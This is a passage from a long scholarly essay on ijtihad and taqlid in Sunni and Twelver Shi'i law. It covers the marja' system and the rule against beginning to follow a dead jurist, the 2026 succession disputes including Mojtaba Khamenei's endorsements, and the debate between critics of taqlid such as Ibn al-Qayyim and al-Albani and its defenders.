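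A mufti who only repeats Hanafi doctrine still has to do this second kind of work for the woman in the marriage case. If he follows the stricter Hanafi view, he can learn from his books that her marriage is valid if the groom is a suitable match, but not whether this groom, with his trade and family, is a suitable match in her town. Al-Haskafi (d. 1677) denied that his generation had any rank of ijtihad. Yet he told muftis to consider changes in custom and people's circumstances, and said there are always people who can do so.

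Al-Marakeby's explanation works well for everyday fatwas but does not cover the argument over cash endowments. There, Abu al-Sa'ud went beyond applying a settled rule when he revived a rejected opinion and defended it by analogy. Sarıtaş seems closer to the truth, at least about leading jurists, though he has shown this only for the Hanafis.

Whether ijtihad stopped therefore depends on which activity the word covers:

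| What a jurist does | What happened |
|---|---|
| Founds a new school | Stopped. By the late tenth century jurists had tacitly agreed to found no more |
| Rejects his founder's ruling because of the texts | Continued openly for centuries. Far fewer jurists claimed the right after about 1500 |
| Answers a new question by analogy | Continued, increasingly under the name of taqlid |
| Chooses among his school's opinions on their merits | Continued. Hanafis first called it ijtihad and later taqlid |
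| Decides whether a rule fits the facts | Continued, and cannot stop while anyone applies the law |

Schacht's date is right only for the first row, and even there it is slightly early, since al-Tabari was still alive in 900. Hallaq is right that there was no consensus and that jurists kept reasoning about new cases. But jurists did retreat from claiming ijtihad, and Hallaq himself dates this to the sixteenth century.

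Anjum (2024), in *Against Impossibility*, points out that historians trained in Western institutions now ask whether modernity has killed the sharia, much as al-Juwayni once asked whether it could die. In Oasis' *Into the crisis of authority in contemporary Sunni Islam*, Martino Diez answers that al-Juwayni's prediction has largely come true. He writes that the caliph, the independent jurist and much of the tradition of the schools are gone, while the rules of worship and the family survive.

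That would put Muslims near the third stage, which seems too far along. When the Hanafi husband in Indonesia asked about his marriage, Sedick could tell him what both the Hanafi and the Shafi'i schools taught. On al-Juwayni's scale, a layperson who can still get such an answer is in the second stage at worst.

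## Twelver Shi'ism, thirteenth century to today: following a living jurist

In the second of al-Juwayni's four stages, the mujtahids have died out and laypeople follow the recorded doctrines of dead ones. Twelver jurists instead require a layperson choosing an authority for the first time to follow a living mujtahid, even though he may be wrong. The rule is surprising for a community that believes God gave it infallible Imams, and its jurists took centuries to settle on it.

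### From infallible Imams to fallible jurists

While the Imams lived openly, their followers could in principle ask them anything, but many lived too far away. *Ijtihād, Taqlid & Ihtiyāt*, a lesson that draws on a book by Sayyid M. Rizvi, describes Shi'is who asked their Imam to name someone in their area. The eighth Imam, 'Ali al-Rida, named two companions, Zakariyya ibn Adam and Yunus ibn 'Abd al-Rahman. Both men could make mistakes, but the Imam was alive to correct them, whereas Twelvers since 941 have had nobody who can do that.

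Early Twelver scholars condemned ijtihad because they associated the word with Sunni analogy and personal opinion. Al-Muhaqqiq al-Hilli (d. 1277) redefined it as the effort to derive rulings from the proofs of the law. He concluded that Twelvers practised it too, as long as analogy was not counted among the proofs. His pupil al-'Allama al-Hilli denied that the Prophet or the Imams had ever performed ijtihad, reasoning that it yields only probable opinions and they had knowledge. Twelvers could therefore accept fallible jurists without implying that the Imams were fallible.

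Twelvers often cite a report from 'Umar ibn Hanzala to support the jurists' authority. He asked the sixth Imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq, what two Shi'is should do if they quarrelled over a debt or an inheritance and an illegitimate ruler controlled the courts. The Imam told them to find a Shi'i who narrated the Imams' reports and knew their rulings, and said, "I appoint him as judge over you." The report is about settling a dispute, so it supports judges more directly than muftis. Rizvi's lesson nevertheless treats it as an endorsement of taqlid, because the report directs Shi'is to people who know the Imams' teachings and away from unauthorised jurists.

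The lesson also argues from common sense that it is foolish for an ignorant person to imitate another ignorant person, or for a learned person to imitate someone less learned, but sensible for a person who wants a house to take a builder's advice. *Ijtihad and Taqlid according to the Shi‘ah* adds that everyone performs ijtihad in a small part of life and taqlid in the rest, and that taqlid is blameworthy for someone who can judge the matter personally. These arguments show that it is reasonable to follow real experts, but not that a jurist who draws inferences from the texts is an expert in what God wants. In the seventeenth century, a group of Twelvers denied that such jurists were.

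### The Akhbari attack

Muhammad Amin al-Astarabadi, who died in the 1620s, accused al-'Allama and his successors of copying the Sunnis. He thought Sunnis needed ijtihad because they had lost their guide when the Prophet died. Twelvers had Imams to ask for more than two centuries afterward, and the Imams' companions wrote down their answers. Astarabadi considered the main Twelver collections reliable and rejected al-'Allama's practice of grading each report by its transmitters. He also held that nobody may act on a merely probable opinion about God's law. His followers became known as the Akhbaris, from the Arabic for "reports", and their opponents as the Usulis, from the Arabic name for legal theory.

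Astarabadi rejected the division of people into mujtahids and muqallids. He held that scholars and farmers alike practise taqlid of the Imams. A farmer who couldn't read Arabic would still have to ask a scholar, but the scholar would tell him what an Imam had said. Ibn Hazm similarly wanted muftis to pass on only what God and the Prophet had commanded. If a scholar only passes on an Imam's words, it makes no difference whether he is alive or dead, and Akhbaris let people follow dead scholars.

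The two sides also disagreed about what to do when the reports give no answer. An Usuli who searches the sources and finds nothing against coffee presumes that people may drink it. Akhbaris generally held that people must avoid whatever might be forbidden, because the Imams had told their followers to hold back from doubtful things.

Usulis replied that the reports contradict one another and that the Imams had left rules for choosing between them. A scholar who applies those rules has to decide which report fits the Qur'an better or which transmitter is more trustworthy. He can get this wrong, so he is performing ijtihad even if he doesn't call it that. Usulis also pointed out that the Imams had complained about forgers.

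The Usulis had the better argument. Astarabadi was right that a jurist's inference is only probable, but his own method needs inference too. He was also right that Twelver jurists had borrowed from Sunnis, since Ergüven found al-Ghazali's phrases in Twelver books, but that doesn't make the Usuli method wrong.

Akhbaris nevertheless dominated the shrine cities of Iraq for much of the eighteenth century. Muhammad Baqir Bihbahani (d. 1791) ended their dominance from Karbala, where his arguments won over a generation of students. He also declared the Akhbaris unbelievers, and historians report that armed men accompanied him. His pupils took over the teaching of law in Iraq and Iran, and only small Akhbari communities survive.

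### One jurist for the whole community

After the Usuli victory, every Twelver who was not a mujtahid had to follow one, and at first most chose a jurist in their own region. Historians disagree about when the office of marja' began. Twelver biographers often trace it back to al-Kulayni in the tenth century, but a common modern view is that Murtada al-Ansari (d. 1864), who taught in Najaf, Iraq, was the first marja' whom Twelvers almost everywhere recognised.

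According to a well-known story, when the leading jurist of Najaf died in 1850, Ansari hesitated to succeed him. He wrote to a former fellow student in Iran whom he thought more learned. The man replied that he had once been the better scholar but had since been busy with people's affairs, while Ansari had kept studying and teaching. If the story is true, both men thought a jurist could lose his learning through lack of practice.

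Pilgrims carried questions and religious dues to Najaf from Iran, India and Lebanon, and the telegraph soon let people send questions faster. A jurist with so many followers could also force a government to reverse a policy. In 1891 Iranians stopped smoking after a ruling issued in the name of Ansari's pupil Mirza Hasan Shirazi, and the shah had to cancel the tobacco monopoly he had granted to a British businessman.

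Muhammad Kazim Yazdi (d. 1919) began his manual *al-'Urwa al-wuthqa* with the rule that, in worship and in dealings with others, every responsible adult must be a mujtahid, follow one, or practise precaution, which means acting so as to satisfy every plausible ruling. He held that a layperson's acts are void if that person neither follows a mujtahid nor practises precaution. Later jurists published their own rulings as notes on his book, and many of them softened his ruling on void acts.

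A layperson cannot learn Yazdi's rule by taqlid, because that would involve the same circular reasoning that al-Ghazali had criticised in the Isma'ilis. Usuli jurists therefore expect her to work out for herself that she has duties, does not know all of them, and must rely on someone who does.

### Finding the most learned

A current version of the rules appears in *Following a Jurist (Taqlīd)*, the first chapter of the manual by Ali al-Sistani, a marja' in Najaf. The jurist must be male, adult, sane, a Twelver, of legitimate birth, alive and dutiful. Sistani defines a dutiful person as one who does what is obligatory and avoids what is forbidden. A layperson can establish this from the jurist's reputation among people who live near him or deal with him.

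She must also follow the most learned mujtahid of her time if she knows, even vaguely, that mujtahids disagree about questions she commonly faces. Almost every adult knows this, so in practice the duty applies to almost everyone. It is stricter than the rule al-Nawawi preferred, which let a layperson ask any qualified mufti.

Supporters of the duty to follow the most learned jurist say that a sensible patient whose doctors disagree follows the better one. They also cite the longer version of Ibn Hanzala's report, in which he asks what to do if the two parties to a dispute choose judges who disagree. The Imam tells him to follow the judge who is more upright, more learned, more truthful and more pious. Opponents can point to al-Rida, who sent people to his companions although he was alive and knew more than any of them. But he did not tell anyone to follow a companion who was known to disagree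 with him, so his practice does not settle whom to follow when experts are known to disagree. Annabaa's *Who Is the Most Learned, and Must One Follow Him?*, an Arabic article, says that jurists still dispute the duty and that it may lapse where it causes hardship.

Sistani gives three ways to identify the most learned jurist. A person may be certain of it herself, which normally requires her to be a scholar. She may accept the word of two learned and dutiful people who can judge who is most learned, provided two others like them do not disagree. Sistani adds that one expert she trusts is enough. Or she may become confident by some other rational means, such as the statements of a group of scholars.

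If she still cannot tell who is more learned, or if the candidates are equal, Sistani tells her to follow the one who researches more thoroughly and is more careful in giving fatwas. If that doesn't settle whom to follow, she may usually choose any of them.

*Ijtihad And Taqlid*, another Twelver primer, tells her to practise precaution while she searches. If one jurist knows more about worship and another more about commerce, it says she should follow each in his own field. A wife need not follow her husband's marja', so a couple may live by different rulings.

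### Precaution

Someone who practises precaution chooses an act that no competent jurist could call a failure of duty. In Rizvi's examples, if one mujtahid says smoking is merely disliked and another says it is forbidden, the cautious person does not smoke. If one says a man on his first pilgrimage must shave his head and another lets him trim his hair, he shaves his head. A traveller who does not know whether to say the full prayer or the shortened one says both.

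The method is harder to apply to the woman who married without her guardian. She should not live with the man as his wife, because the marriage may be invalid, or marry anyone else, because it may be valid. She can get out of this position only by changing the facts, for example by getting her father's consent and repeating the ceremony, or by having her husband divorce her.

In some cases no cautious act exists. Suppose a trustee holds money that belongs to one of two orphans, and jurists disagree about which. If he gives it to either child, he may be giving away the other's money, and if he keeps it, he wrongs its owner. Precaution also requires a good deal of learning, because a person must know all the plausible rulings to satisfy them. *Ijtihad And Taqlid* says that only a few people know how to do it, which leaves taqlid as the only practical choice for most.

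When a marja' advises something "based on precaution", the follower's duty depends on whether the marja' has also given a fatwa on the matter. If he gives a fatwa and adds a stricter course "based on precaution", the follower may ignore the addition. Sistani gives the example of a dirty vessel that one washing makes pure, although three are better. If the marja' gives no fatwa, the follower must either take the precaution or act on the fatwa of the next most learned mujtahid.

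Suppose a marja' writes only that, based on precaution, a grown woman who manages her own affairs should have her father's permission to marry. A woman who follows him may marry without it if the next most learned mujtahid has ruled that she does not need it. She could not do this if her marja' had written plainly that she needs permission. She can tell from his wording whether she may follow another jurist on the question, whereas the person who questioned the Sunni judge Abu Hamid could not tell this from the judge's bare "No".

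### Why not follow a dead jurist?

The Twelver rule about dead jurists forbids a layperson to *begin* following one. Usuli jurists have given several arguments for it.

One argument for requiring a living jurist rests on the wording of the sources. The Qur'an tells people to ask those who know and to heed those who warn them, and Ibn Hanzala's report sends them to a man who can judge their case. People can't ask a dead jurist a question. This argument is weak, because Sistani lets people learn a living jurist's fatwa by reading his manual, and the manual doesn't change when he dies.

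A second argument is that a jurist's opinion ends with his life. A mujtahid who goes mad or forgets his learning loses his authority, and death seems a more complete loss than either. Some Sunnis had argued similarly. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi reasoned that a scholar's dissent prevents a consensus while he lives but not after he dies, so a dead man has no opinion to follow.

Al-Nawawi answered this in his manual on fatwas. He reports a minority Shafi'i view that a layperson may not follow the dead, and calls it weak. He argues that schools do not die with their founders, and that a judge may still rely on the testimony of a witness who dies before the verdict. The comparison is a good one, because death gives no reason to doubt what a jurist wrote in good health. Madness is different because a jurist may have been unsound for some time before anyone noticed.

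Many Usulis also appealed to consensus among themselves. That consensus was incomplete, because Mirza Qummi, a pupil of Bihbahani, allowed people to follow dead jurists, as the Akhbaris did.

Abu al-Qasim al-Khu'i, the leading marja' in Najaf until 1992, argued against following dead jurists from the duty to follow the most learned. If laypeople could follow the dead, they would have to compare all the mujtahids who ever lived and follow the most learned of them. Every Twelver in every century might then owe obedience to one man, as if there were a thirteenth Imam, which al-Khu'i thought plainly contrary to Shi'i belief. His argument works only for people who accept that duty, and a critic could reply that later jurists build on earlier ones and so may surpass them. But it does explain why following dead jurists is a bigger problem for Twelvers than for Sunnis, who may choose among four founders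 without having to decide which was best.

Sunnis also had a practical reason to allow following dead jurists. Al-Nawawi thought the ban on following them especially weak "in these times", when independent mujtahids had long since disappeared. Accepting the ban would have left most laypeople with nobody to follow. Usulis believed they still had mujtahids in every generation, so the ban was less of a problem for them.

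In daily life the two systems are closer than the rule suggests. A Sunni who follows Abu Hanifa normally asks a living mufti, who applies the old doctrine to her case, and a Twelver follows a living marja' who learned the law largely by studying dead jurists. The systems differ most when the living jurist disagrees with the dead one, because a marja' must follow his own conclusion while a lower-ranking mufti must give the founder's.

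Twelvers make an exception for people who were already following a jurist when he died. The main argument relies on a principle of legal theory that a known state of affairs continues until there is evidence that it has ended. The jurist's rulings bound his followers while he lived, and his death does not prove any of those rulings false. A person who never followed him has no earlier state to continue. This explains why the two cases differ, but it undercuts the claim that a jurist's opinion ends with his life. Sistani says that for existing followers, a jurist's authority after death is the same as before.

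### A follower's options after al-Khu'i

We can apply the rules in current manuals to a hypothetical woman in Basra who had followed al-Khu'i for twenty years when he died in August 1992.

She cannot use al-Khu'i's own manual to decide whether to keep following him, because that would assume he still has the authority in question. Yazdi had seen this problem and ruled that a follower must get a living mujtahid's permission to keep following a dead one. *Ijtihad And Taqlid* warns that anyone who does so without permission is in the same position as someone who follows nobody.

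So she has to find the most learned living jurist first. The candidates in 1992 included Sistani and 'Abd al-A'la al-Sabzawari in Najaf and Muhammad Rida Gulpaygani in Qom, the main centre of Twelver learning in Iran. She cannot choose Khomeini, because he died in 1989. Suppose two scholars she trusts name Sistani and nobody equally qualified contradicts them.

Sistani's manual now requires her to compare Sistani with al-Khu'i, his former teacher, and follow whichever is more learned, even if that means staying with al-Khu'i. If she can't find out, she follows the more careful of the two or chooses between them. *Ijtihad And Taqlid* is less strict about the choice, permitting her to stay but recommending that she move. It is stricter afterwards, forbidding her to go back to al-Khu'i once she has moved.

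If a follower stays with her jurist after he dies, she keeps his rulings on prayer, fasting and trade. She must follow a living mujtahid on questions he never answered, and there will be more of those questions every year.

Her daughter turns nine, by the Islamic calendar, a month after the funeral. *Ijtihad And Taqlid* counts a girl of that age as responsible for her religious duties. The girl cannot start following al-Khu'i, although her mother still uses his manual, so the two may pray by different rulings.

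A follower who moved to Sabzawari would have faced the question again within a year, when Sabzawari died in 1993. Yazdi had also considered what she should do if her third marja' told her to stay with a dead jurist. He thought she should stay with the second jurist rather than return to the first, though he advised caution where the two differed.

### The deaths of 2026

These rules were needed unusually often in 2026. Press TV's *Leader hails deceased Grand Ayatollah Vahid Khorasani as pillar of seminary education* (2026) records the most recent death of a major marja', Hossein Vahid Khorasani of Qom, in November. He was 108, according to the Pakistani outlet Express News (2026). Musa Shobeiri Zanjani had died in September at 98, as Press TV reported, and Muhammad Ishaq al-Fayyaz in June at 96. The news coverage of Vahid Khorasani's death dealt with tributes and the funeral. Under the general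 rule, his followers were to ask a living mujtahid whether to keep following him.

Followers of another dead marja', Iran's supreme leader Ali Khamenei, did get a public answer. American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him in office. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Dozens of Shi'i Theologians Recognise Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026), some of the father's followers asked whether they could now follow the son, and three senior clerics replied on 29 November. One called it "permissible and preferable". Another said the son was undoubtedly qualified to give fatwas.

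On 2 December the board of the Society of Seminary Teachers of Qom agreed. Stephen N R's *Unseen for nine months* lists the board's grounds: his studies under senior scholars, more than 25 years of teaching advanced courses, and his selection as supreme leader. By 6 December the published list of supporters had 41 names.

Hasan Javaheri, who teaches law in Najaf and was named on an earlier list, called the report of his support a pure lie, according to Gooya News's *"A Pure Lie"* (2026). He said that people had asked for his endorsement and he had refused. In his view, the vote that made Mojtaba Khamenei leader did not make him a marja', and Khamenei was not yet a mujtahid, though he could become one by further study and teaching.

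Javaheri is right about the vote, because Sistani's conditions concern learning and character, and winning an office isn't evidence of either. The new leader's years of study and teaching are better evidence, though critics noted that he had published no major work of law.

A follower of the father can weigh the endorsements by Sistani's test, under which two experts who deny that a man is a mujtahid cancel two who affirm it. Javaheri is only one expert, but a follower who trusts him more than the others has good reason to hold back. The replies also leave part of the question open, because a man can be qualified to give fatwas without being the most learned, and Sistani's rule requires following the most learned where jurists disagree. Followers could also stay with the father's rulings if the living jurist they consulted allowed it.

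### Rankings, money and governments

The argument over Mojtaba Khamenei illustrates a general weakness in the system. Laypeople have to rely on experts to rank other experts, and these experts are usually pupils or colleagues of the candidates. Even a long list of endorsements is weak evidence if the endorsers had the same reason to sign. Haberler's *İran'da en az 25 din alimi Mücteba Hamaney'i taklit mercii olarak tanıdı* (2026) reports that some of the clerics who endorsed Khamenei sat in the Assembly of Experts, the body that elects the supreme leader.

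Even impartial experts might disagree about who is most learned, because there is no single measure of learning. One jurist may be the best at legal theory and another at judging transmitters. A second Annabaa article, *Religious Authority and the Diversity of Ijtihad*, defends having several marja's, arguing that it prevents a monopoly of opinion and gives people more solutions to choose from. That is a reasonable defence of the system as it works, but it is hard to reconcile with the duty to follow the most learned jurist, because if everyone succeeded in doing so, there would usually be only one marja'.

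Money makes the rankings harder to trust. Twelvers owe a religious tax called khums, a fifth of their surplus income, and they usually pay half or more of it to their marja' or his agents. He spends much of it on stipends for seminary students, who become the local clerics whom laypeople ask to name the most learned jurist. A marja' with many followers can therefore pay for more of the people who recommend him. Gooya News also reports that when the endorsements of Mojtaba Khamenei appeared, the Fars news agency published a picture of a khums receipt with a seal attributed to him and said that people could now pay their dues to his office.

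Mutahhari had criticised these finances in the early 1960s, arguing that clergy who live on believers' donations are afraid to tell them anything unwelcome. In his view, the Shi'i clergy had power but no freedom, while Egypt's Sunni clergy had the opposite problem because the state paid them. The dues did keep the marja's independent of governments, and Shirazi could hardly have defied the shah on a government salary.

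Governments have still interfered. After the Iraqi uprising of 1991, Saddam Hussein's government detained al-Khu'i and made him appear on television with Saddam. In Iran in 1982, the Society of Seminary Teachers declared that Kazem Shariatmadari, a rival of Khomeini with a large following, was no longer fit to be a marja'. The government had accused him of knowing about a plot against it. Whether or not the accusation was true, his followers could learn more from the declaration about his politics than about his knowledge of the law.

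Vahid Khorasani was among those who resisted. Gooya News's *The Marja' Who Called Philosophy Nonsense* (2026) reports that in 2014 he condemned the hasty promotion of men to the rank of marja', which some people took as a criticism of Ali Khamenei. When the Society asked him to correct or soften his remarks about prison sentences, he said he had thought about them and would not take them back. According to a Qom teacher whom Gooya News cites, some people wanted the government-appointed prayer leader of Mashhad to lead the funeral prayer after Vahid Khorasani's death, but his son refused. Another cleric led the prayer.

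The list of seven acceptable marja's that the Society published in 1994 shows the limits of official influence most clearly. It included Ali Khamenei, Vahid Khorasani and Shobeiri Zanjani but left out Sistani, who still became one of the most widely followed marja's in the world.

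## The fourteenth to twentieth centuries: attacks on taqlid and the replies

From the fourteenth century onwards, several writers accused jurists of the Sunni schools of putting human opinion in place of revelation, as the Akhbaris also accused jurists of doing. These critics criticised different people, though readers often treat them as one movement against taqlid. Most condemned scholars who could check the evidence for a ruling and didn't. Some also condemned anyone who tied himself to a single school. Very few objected to a farmer asking a scholar what to do, though the critics disagreed about what he should ask for.

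| Critic | A scholar who could check the evidence | A person bound to one school | A layperson who asks a scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350) | Must check it | Wrong to rank one man's views with revelation | Excused, if he can do no better |
| Shah Wali Allah (d. 1762) | Must prefer a sound report to his school | Acceptable, if he would give way to proof | Acceptable |
| Al-Shawkani (d. 1834) | Must check it | Wrong | Should ask for the text, not the scholar's opinion |
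| 'Abduh (d. 1905) and Rida (d. 1935) | Must check it, and reinterpret where needed | Wrong, and harmful to Muslim society | Should learn the reasons |
| Al-Albani (d. 1999) | Must check it | Wrong where a sound report disagrees | Should follow the proof as far as he is able |

### Ibn al-Qayyim's three kinds of taqlid

Ibn al-Qayyim made the longest of these attacks in *I'lam al-muwaqqi'in*, a book about giving fatwas. The Humble I lists three situations in which he forbade taqlid. A person may not ignore revelation and be content with the ways of his forefathers. He may not follow a man without knowing whether that man is qualified. And he may not keep following someone after a proof has shown that person is wrong.

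Al-Kiranawi (2011) complains in his point-by-point refutation, *Al-Din al-Qayyim*, that Ibn al-Qayyim never spelled out the required and permitted kinds of taqlid, and reconstructs them from Ibn al-Qayyim's arguments. In this reconstruction, people must accept upright witnesses and reliable transmitters of the Prophet's words, and a scholar may follow a more learned one when he finds no clear text. Ibn al-Qayyim compared a person who can learn the truth from proofs but prefers taqlid to someone who eats carrion when he could have properly slaughtered meat. A starving man may eat carrion, so the comparison suggests that people who can't examine proofs may practise taqlid.

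Ibn al-Qayyim was criticizing scholars who followed their school against evidence they could not answer, as some did on divorce. If a husband pronounced three divorces at once, the four schools counted all three, and he could not remarry his wife until she had married another man and that marriage had ended. But a report in Muslim's hadith collection says that such a statement counted as one divorce in the Prophet's lifetime. Ibn al-Qayyim and Ibn Taymiyya also counted it as one. They held that a scholar who knew the report, had no answer to it and still gave his school's ruling was putting the school above the Prophet.

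Ibn al-Qayyim asked such scholars whether the founder of their school could have missed something the Prophet decreed. If they said no, they were ranking the founder above Abu Bakr and 'Umar, who had both missed some of the Prophet's decrees. If they said yes, they had to explain what they would do when they found a decree he had missed.

He also answered the argument from farming and trade that al-Ghazali had used. The Companions had farmed and traded while learning their religion, he said, and a person needs to know only the rules that concern him. He estimated that the law rests mainly on about 500 reports, with about 4,000 more for the details. He also argued that if God had told people to follow the most learned jurist, they would find it harder to identify him than to learn what the texts require.

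### Al-Kiranawi's answer

Al-Kiranawi, an Indian Hanafi, had finished a draft by 1938 as part of the introduction to a twenty-volume collection of reports that support Hanafi law. His best argument answers a critic who says that Abu Hanifa contradicted a sound report. The critic relies on the fifteenth-century scholar Ibn Hajar, who graded the report as sound. But Ibn Hajar may have misjudged a transmitter, and a reliable transmitter may have misremembered. The report may not mean what the critic thinks, or a later text may have cancelled it. A layperson has to take somebody's word at every step, and al-Kiranawi sees no reason why it should be Ibn Hajar's rather than Abu Hanifa's.

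Ibn al-Qayyim answered that trusting a witness or a transmitter is not like trusting a jurist, because witnesses and transmitters tell people what they saw or heard, while a jurist tells them what he thinks. Al-Kiranawi replied that transmitters usually passed on the sense of the Prophet's words as they had understood it, so their reports already include their own judgment. The law also accepts some expert opinions outright, such as a specialist's estimate of a crop.

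This shows that everyone trusts someone, which al-Ghazali had already conceded when he let full mujtahids rely on al-Bukhari's collection. It doesn't show that a person may trust one founder on every question, and certainly not that a scholar may do so after finding good evidence against the founder's view.

Al-Kiranawi is weakest on that last point. He says that a muqallid can produce evidence for his school but not against it, and need not leave its ruling even if the other side's evidence seems stronger to him. A scholar who accepts this can read all his life without ever changing a ruling as a result. Al-Kiranawi defends this position by setting a very high standard for ijtihad. He cites Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who shook his head at a man with 300,000 reports and only wavered at 400,000. Al-Ghazali had set a much lower standard, asking for a corrected copy of one good collection.

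The courts offer a better defence of scholars who kept to their schools. In 1265 the Mamluk sultan Baybars set up a system with a chief judge for each of the four schools, and letters of appointment obliged judges to rule by their own school's doctrine. Bori (2015), in a review of *On Taqlīd*, a translation of Ibn al-Qayyim's chapters, cites the historian Yossef Rapoport's conclusion that the arrangement was meant to make justice both flexible and predictable. A woman who had married without her guardian could look for a Hanafi judge and know how he would rule. Ibn al-Qayyim raises a serious question when he asks how a judge can take life and property on an opinion he hasn't verified, but he gives little weight to what litigants lose when they can't predict the verdict.

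### Shah Wali Allah and al-Shawkani on what a layperson may do

Shah Wali Allah of Delhi admired the hadith scholars and still defended the schools. *Shah Wali Allah on Taqlid* (Khalid, 2023) quotes passages in which he discusses Ibn Hazm's ban on taqlid. He says the ban covers an unlearned man who believes that his jurist cannot err and is determined to keep following him even if proof against the jurist comes to light. He exempts a man who wants to obey the Prophet, does not know what the Prophet said on some point, and follows a scholar he takes to be right.

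Two neighbours may therefore act on the same fatwa while only one of them sins, because only one would refuse to change. Shah Wali Allah thought the four schools especially useful in an age when people made little effort and everyone was delighted with his own opinion. But he did not think a layperson really belonged to any of them: "the school of the common person is the fatwa of his mufti."

His test works well for a scholar, who will eventually encounter evidence against his school and either accept it or not. It works less well for an ordinary believer, who may be willing to accept such evidence but never encounter a proof she could recognise as one.

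Al-Shawkani, who came from a Zaydi Shi'i background and was chief judge of Yemen for almost four decades, thought a layperson should ask a scholar what God or the Prophet said about her case. The scholar should give her the text and explain it if she doesn't understand. Al-Shawkani denied that this was taqlid, because she is accepting a report and not an opinion. He also argued that Qur'an 16:43, read in context, is not about consulting jurists.

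Al-Kiranawi drew the opposite conclusion from this. He argued that if God sent pagans to earlier communities for an answer about something as basic as prophecy, ignorant Muslims have all the more reason to ask scholars about details. Ibn al-Qayyim had taken the verse's phrase "the people of remembrance" to mean that one should ask about the "remembrance", the Qur'an and hadith. Al-Kiranawi replied that the verse specifies whom to ask, not what to ask about. He is right about the wording, but it leaves open whether the scholar must give his evidence.

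### Did imitation cause Muslim decline?

By the late nineteenth century, European powers ruled much of the Muslim world. Muhammad 'Abduh, Egypt's grand mufti from 1899, and his Syrian pupil Rashid Rida, who founded the journal *al-Manar* in Cairo, blamed taqlid for much of this weakness. They argued that the Qur'an appeals to reason, and that people who stop asking for reasons in religion lose the habit elsewhere. They also complained that jurists who would not look beyond old manuals had no answers for modern commerce and government, so rulers turned to European codes.

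'Abduh issued his best-known fatwa in reply to a Muslim from the Transvaal in southern Africa, who asked him in 1903 whether Muslims there could wear European hats, eat meat that Christians had slaughtered in their own way, and pray behind an imam of another school. 'Abduh allowed all three, and conservative opponents attacked him, especially for allowing the meat.

Later writers have repeated the larger claim. Al 'Alwani wrote in 1991 that the Muslim community entered its crisis only after taqlid had gradually replaced ijtihad. Shabbar's *Ijtihad and Renewal* also connects deference to the schools with the stagnation of Muslim societies.

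The dates don't fit this explanation well, because the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453 and besieged Vienna in 1529, long after most jurists had begun to practise taqlid openly. Cause and effect may also run the other way. Shah Wali Allah thought that taqlid had spread because rival jurists contradicted each other's fatwas until one of them cited a dead authority, and because judges became so corrupt that the public trusted only verdicts that someone had given before. Al 'Alwani himself concedes that legal ijtihad never entirely stopped, and blames a wider intellectual malaise. If he is right, the jurists' taqlid looks more like a symptom of that malaise. The practical complaint about commerce and imported codes is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on taqlid having caused the fall of empires.

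### Why bind oneself to one school?

Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani Hanafi, defends the practice that the critics disliked most, following a single founder, without claiming that God commanded it. In *Issuing a Fatwa on the Ruling of Another Madhhab*, he describes this duty as a precaution that jurists imposed to stop people from following their desires. In *Following A Madhhab*, by Usmani, Murad and colleagues, he explains why the danger grew once scholars had written down the schools' doctrines. People in the first generations asked whichever scholar was at hand and could not easily know the answer beforehand, whereas later generations could look up the answers of all four schools before deciding whom to ask.

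A question in IslamWeb's *Guidelines on Following the Four Madhhabs and Moving Between Them* (2026) illustrates the temptation. A reader who says he has already read many fatwas on the subject asks whether he may follow the Hanbali school for full baths, the Shafi'i school for washing before prayer, the Maliki school for cleaning himself after using the toilet, and the Hanafi school for prayer.

Mixing schools can also produce an act that none of them accepts. Hanafis hold that flowing blood cancels ritual purity but that touching a woman doesn't. Shafi'is hold the reverse. A man who bleeds, touches his wife and then prays without washing can cite the Shafi'is on the bleeding and the Hanafis on the touching, but both schools consider his prayer void.

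In British India, however, this precaution seriously harmed some women. Under the prevailing Hanafi doctrine, a woman whose husband had disappeared might have to wait to remarry until he would have died of old age. Some women left Islam in the hope that a court would end their marriages. In the early 1930s Ashraf 'Ali Thanawi, who had supervised al-Kiranawi's book and was not a critic of taqlid, consulted Maliki jurists and adopted their much shorter waiting period. His solution fits Usmani's reasoning, because the rule exists to restrain self-serving choice, and a mufti who helps an abandoned wife this way is not serving himself. But she still depends on muftis to notice that the rule is harming her.

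### Al-Albani and al-Buti

Nasir al-Din al-Albani, the son of an Albanian Hanafi scholar, grew up in Damascus, repaired watches for a living and largely taught himself hadith. He graded thousands of reports and told Muslims to follow the sound ones whatever their school said. His popular manual on the Prophet's prayer gives the reports for each posture. His rulings could be stricter than those of the schools as well as more lenient. For example, he cited several reports to forbid women to wear gold rings and bracelets, which jurists had generally allowed.

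Muhammad Sa'id Ramadan al-Buti, a Syrian Shafi'i, answered this movement around 1970 in a book whose title calls abandoning the schools the most dangerous innovation threatening Islamic law. He recounts a conversation with a visitor who said he compared the founders' proofs and took whichever was closest to the Qur'an and the Prophet's example. Al-Buti asked him about a man who has had five thousand Syrian pounds for six months and then buys goods to trade with, and whether he owes the alms tax after six more months or a full year after buying the goods. He pointed to the shelves of commentaries and hadith and invited his guest to work it out. The visitor said this would take research, and that they had met to discuss something else.

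Al-Buti tells the story himself, so his opponent comes off badly. His point still stands, because a shopkeeper needs the answer this year. Al-Buti feared that if everyone did their own legal research, the law would break up into private readings, much as buildings would fall down if everyone were their own engineer.

Al 'Alwani, himself a critic of taqlid, gives examples of what al-Buti feared. Some modern writers have moved the Friday prayer to Sunday in Western countries, and others have permitted pork because farmers now keep pigs in clean conditions. But al 'Alwani attributes these rulings to secularists who wanted to Westernise the law. Al-Albani's followers would have rejected them, since they took the texts more literally than the schools did. Al-Albani also did not ask everyone to become a mujtahid. Between the mujtahid and the muqallid he placed people who cannot derive rulings but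 can follow a proof when shown one, and his case depends on whether there are many of them.

### Can a layperson assess a proof?

Ibn al-Qayyim defined ittiba' as walking the same path as the person one follows and producing what he produced. Al 'Alwani, in *The Scope of Taqlid*, similarly says that a layperson should ask how the jurist reached his ruling, that the jurist must tell her, and that she should then weigh the evidence. He says this does not require laypeople to perform ijtihad, but when the texts seem to conflict, weighing them is most of what ijtihad consists of.

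Suppose the woman who married without her guardian asks for proof, and a scholar shows her the report in which the Prophet calls such a marriage invalid. Its wording is plain and al-Albani graded it sound, so it seems to answer her question.

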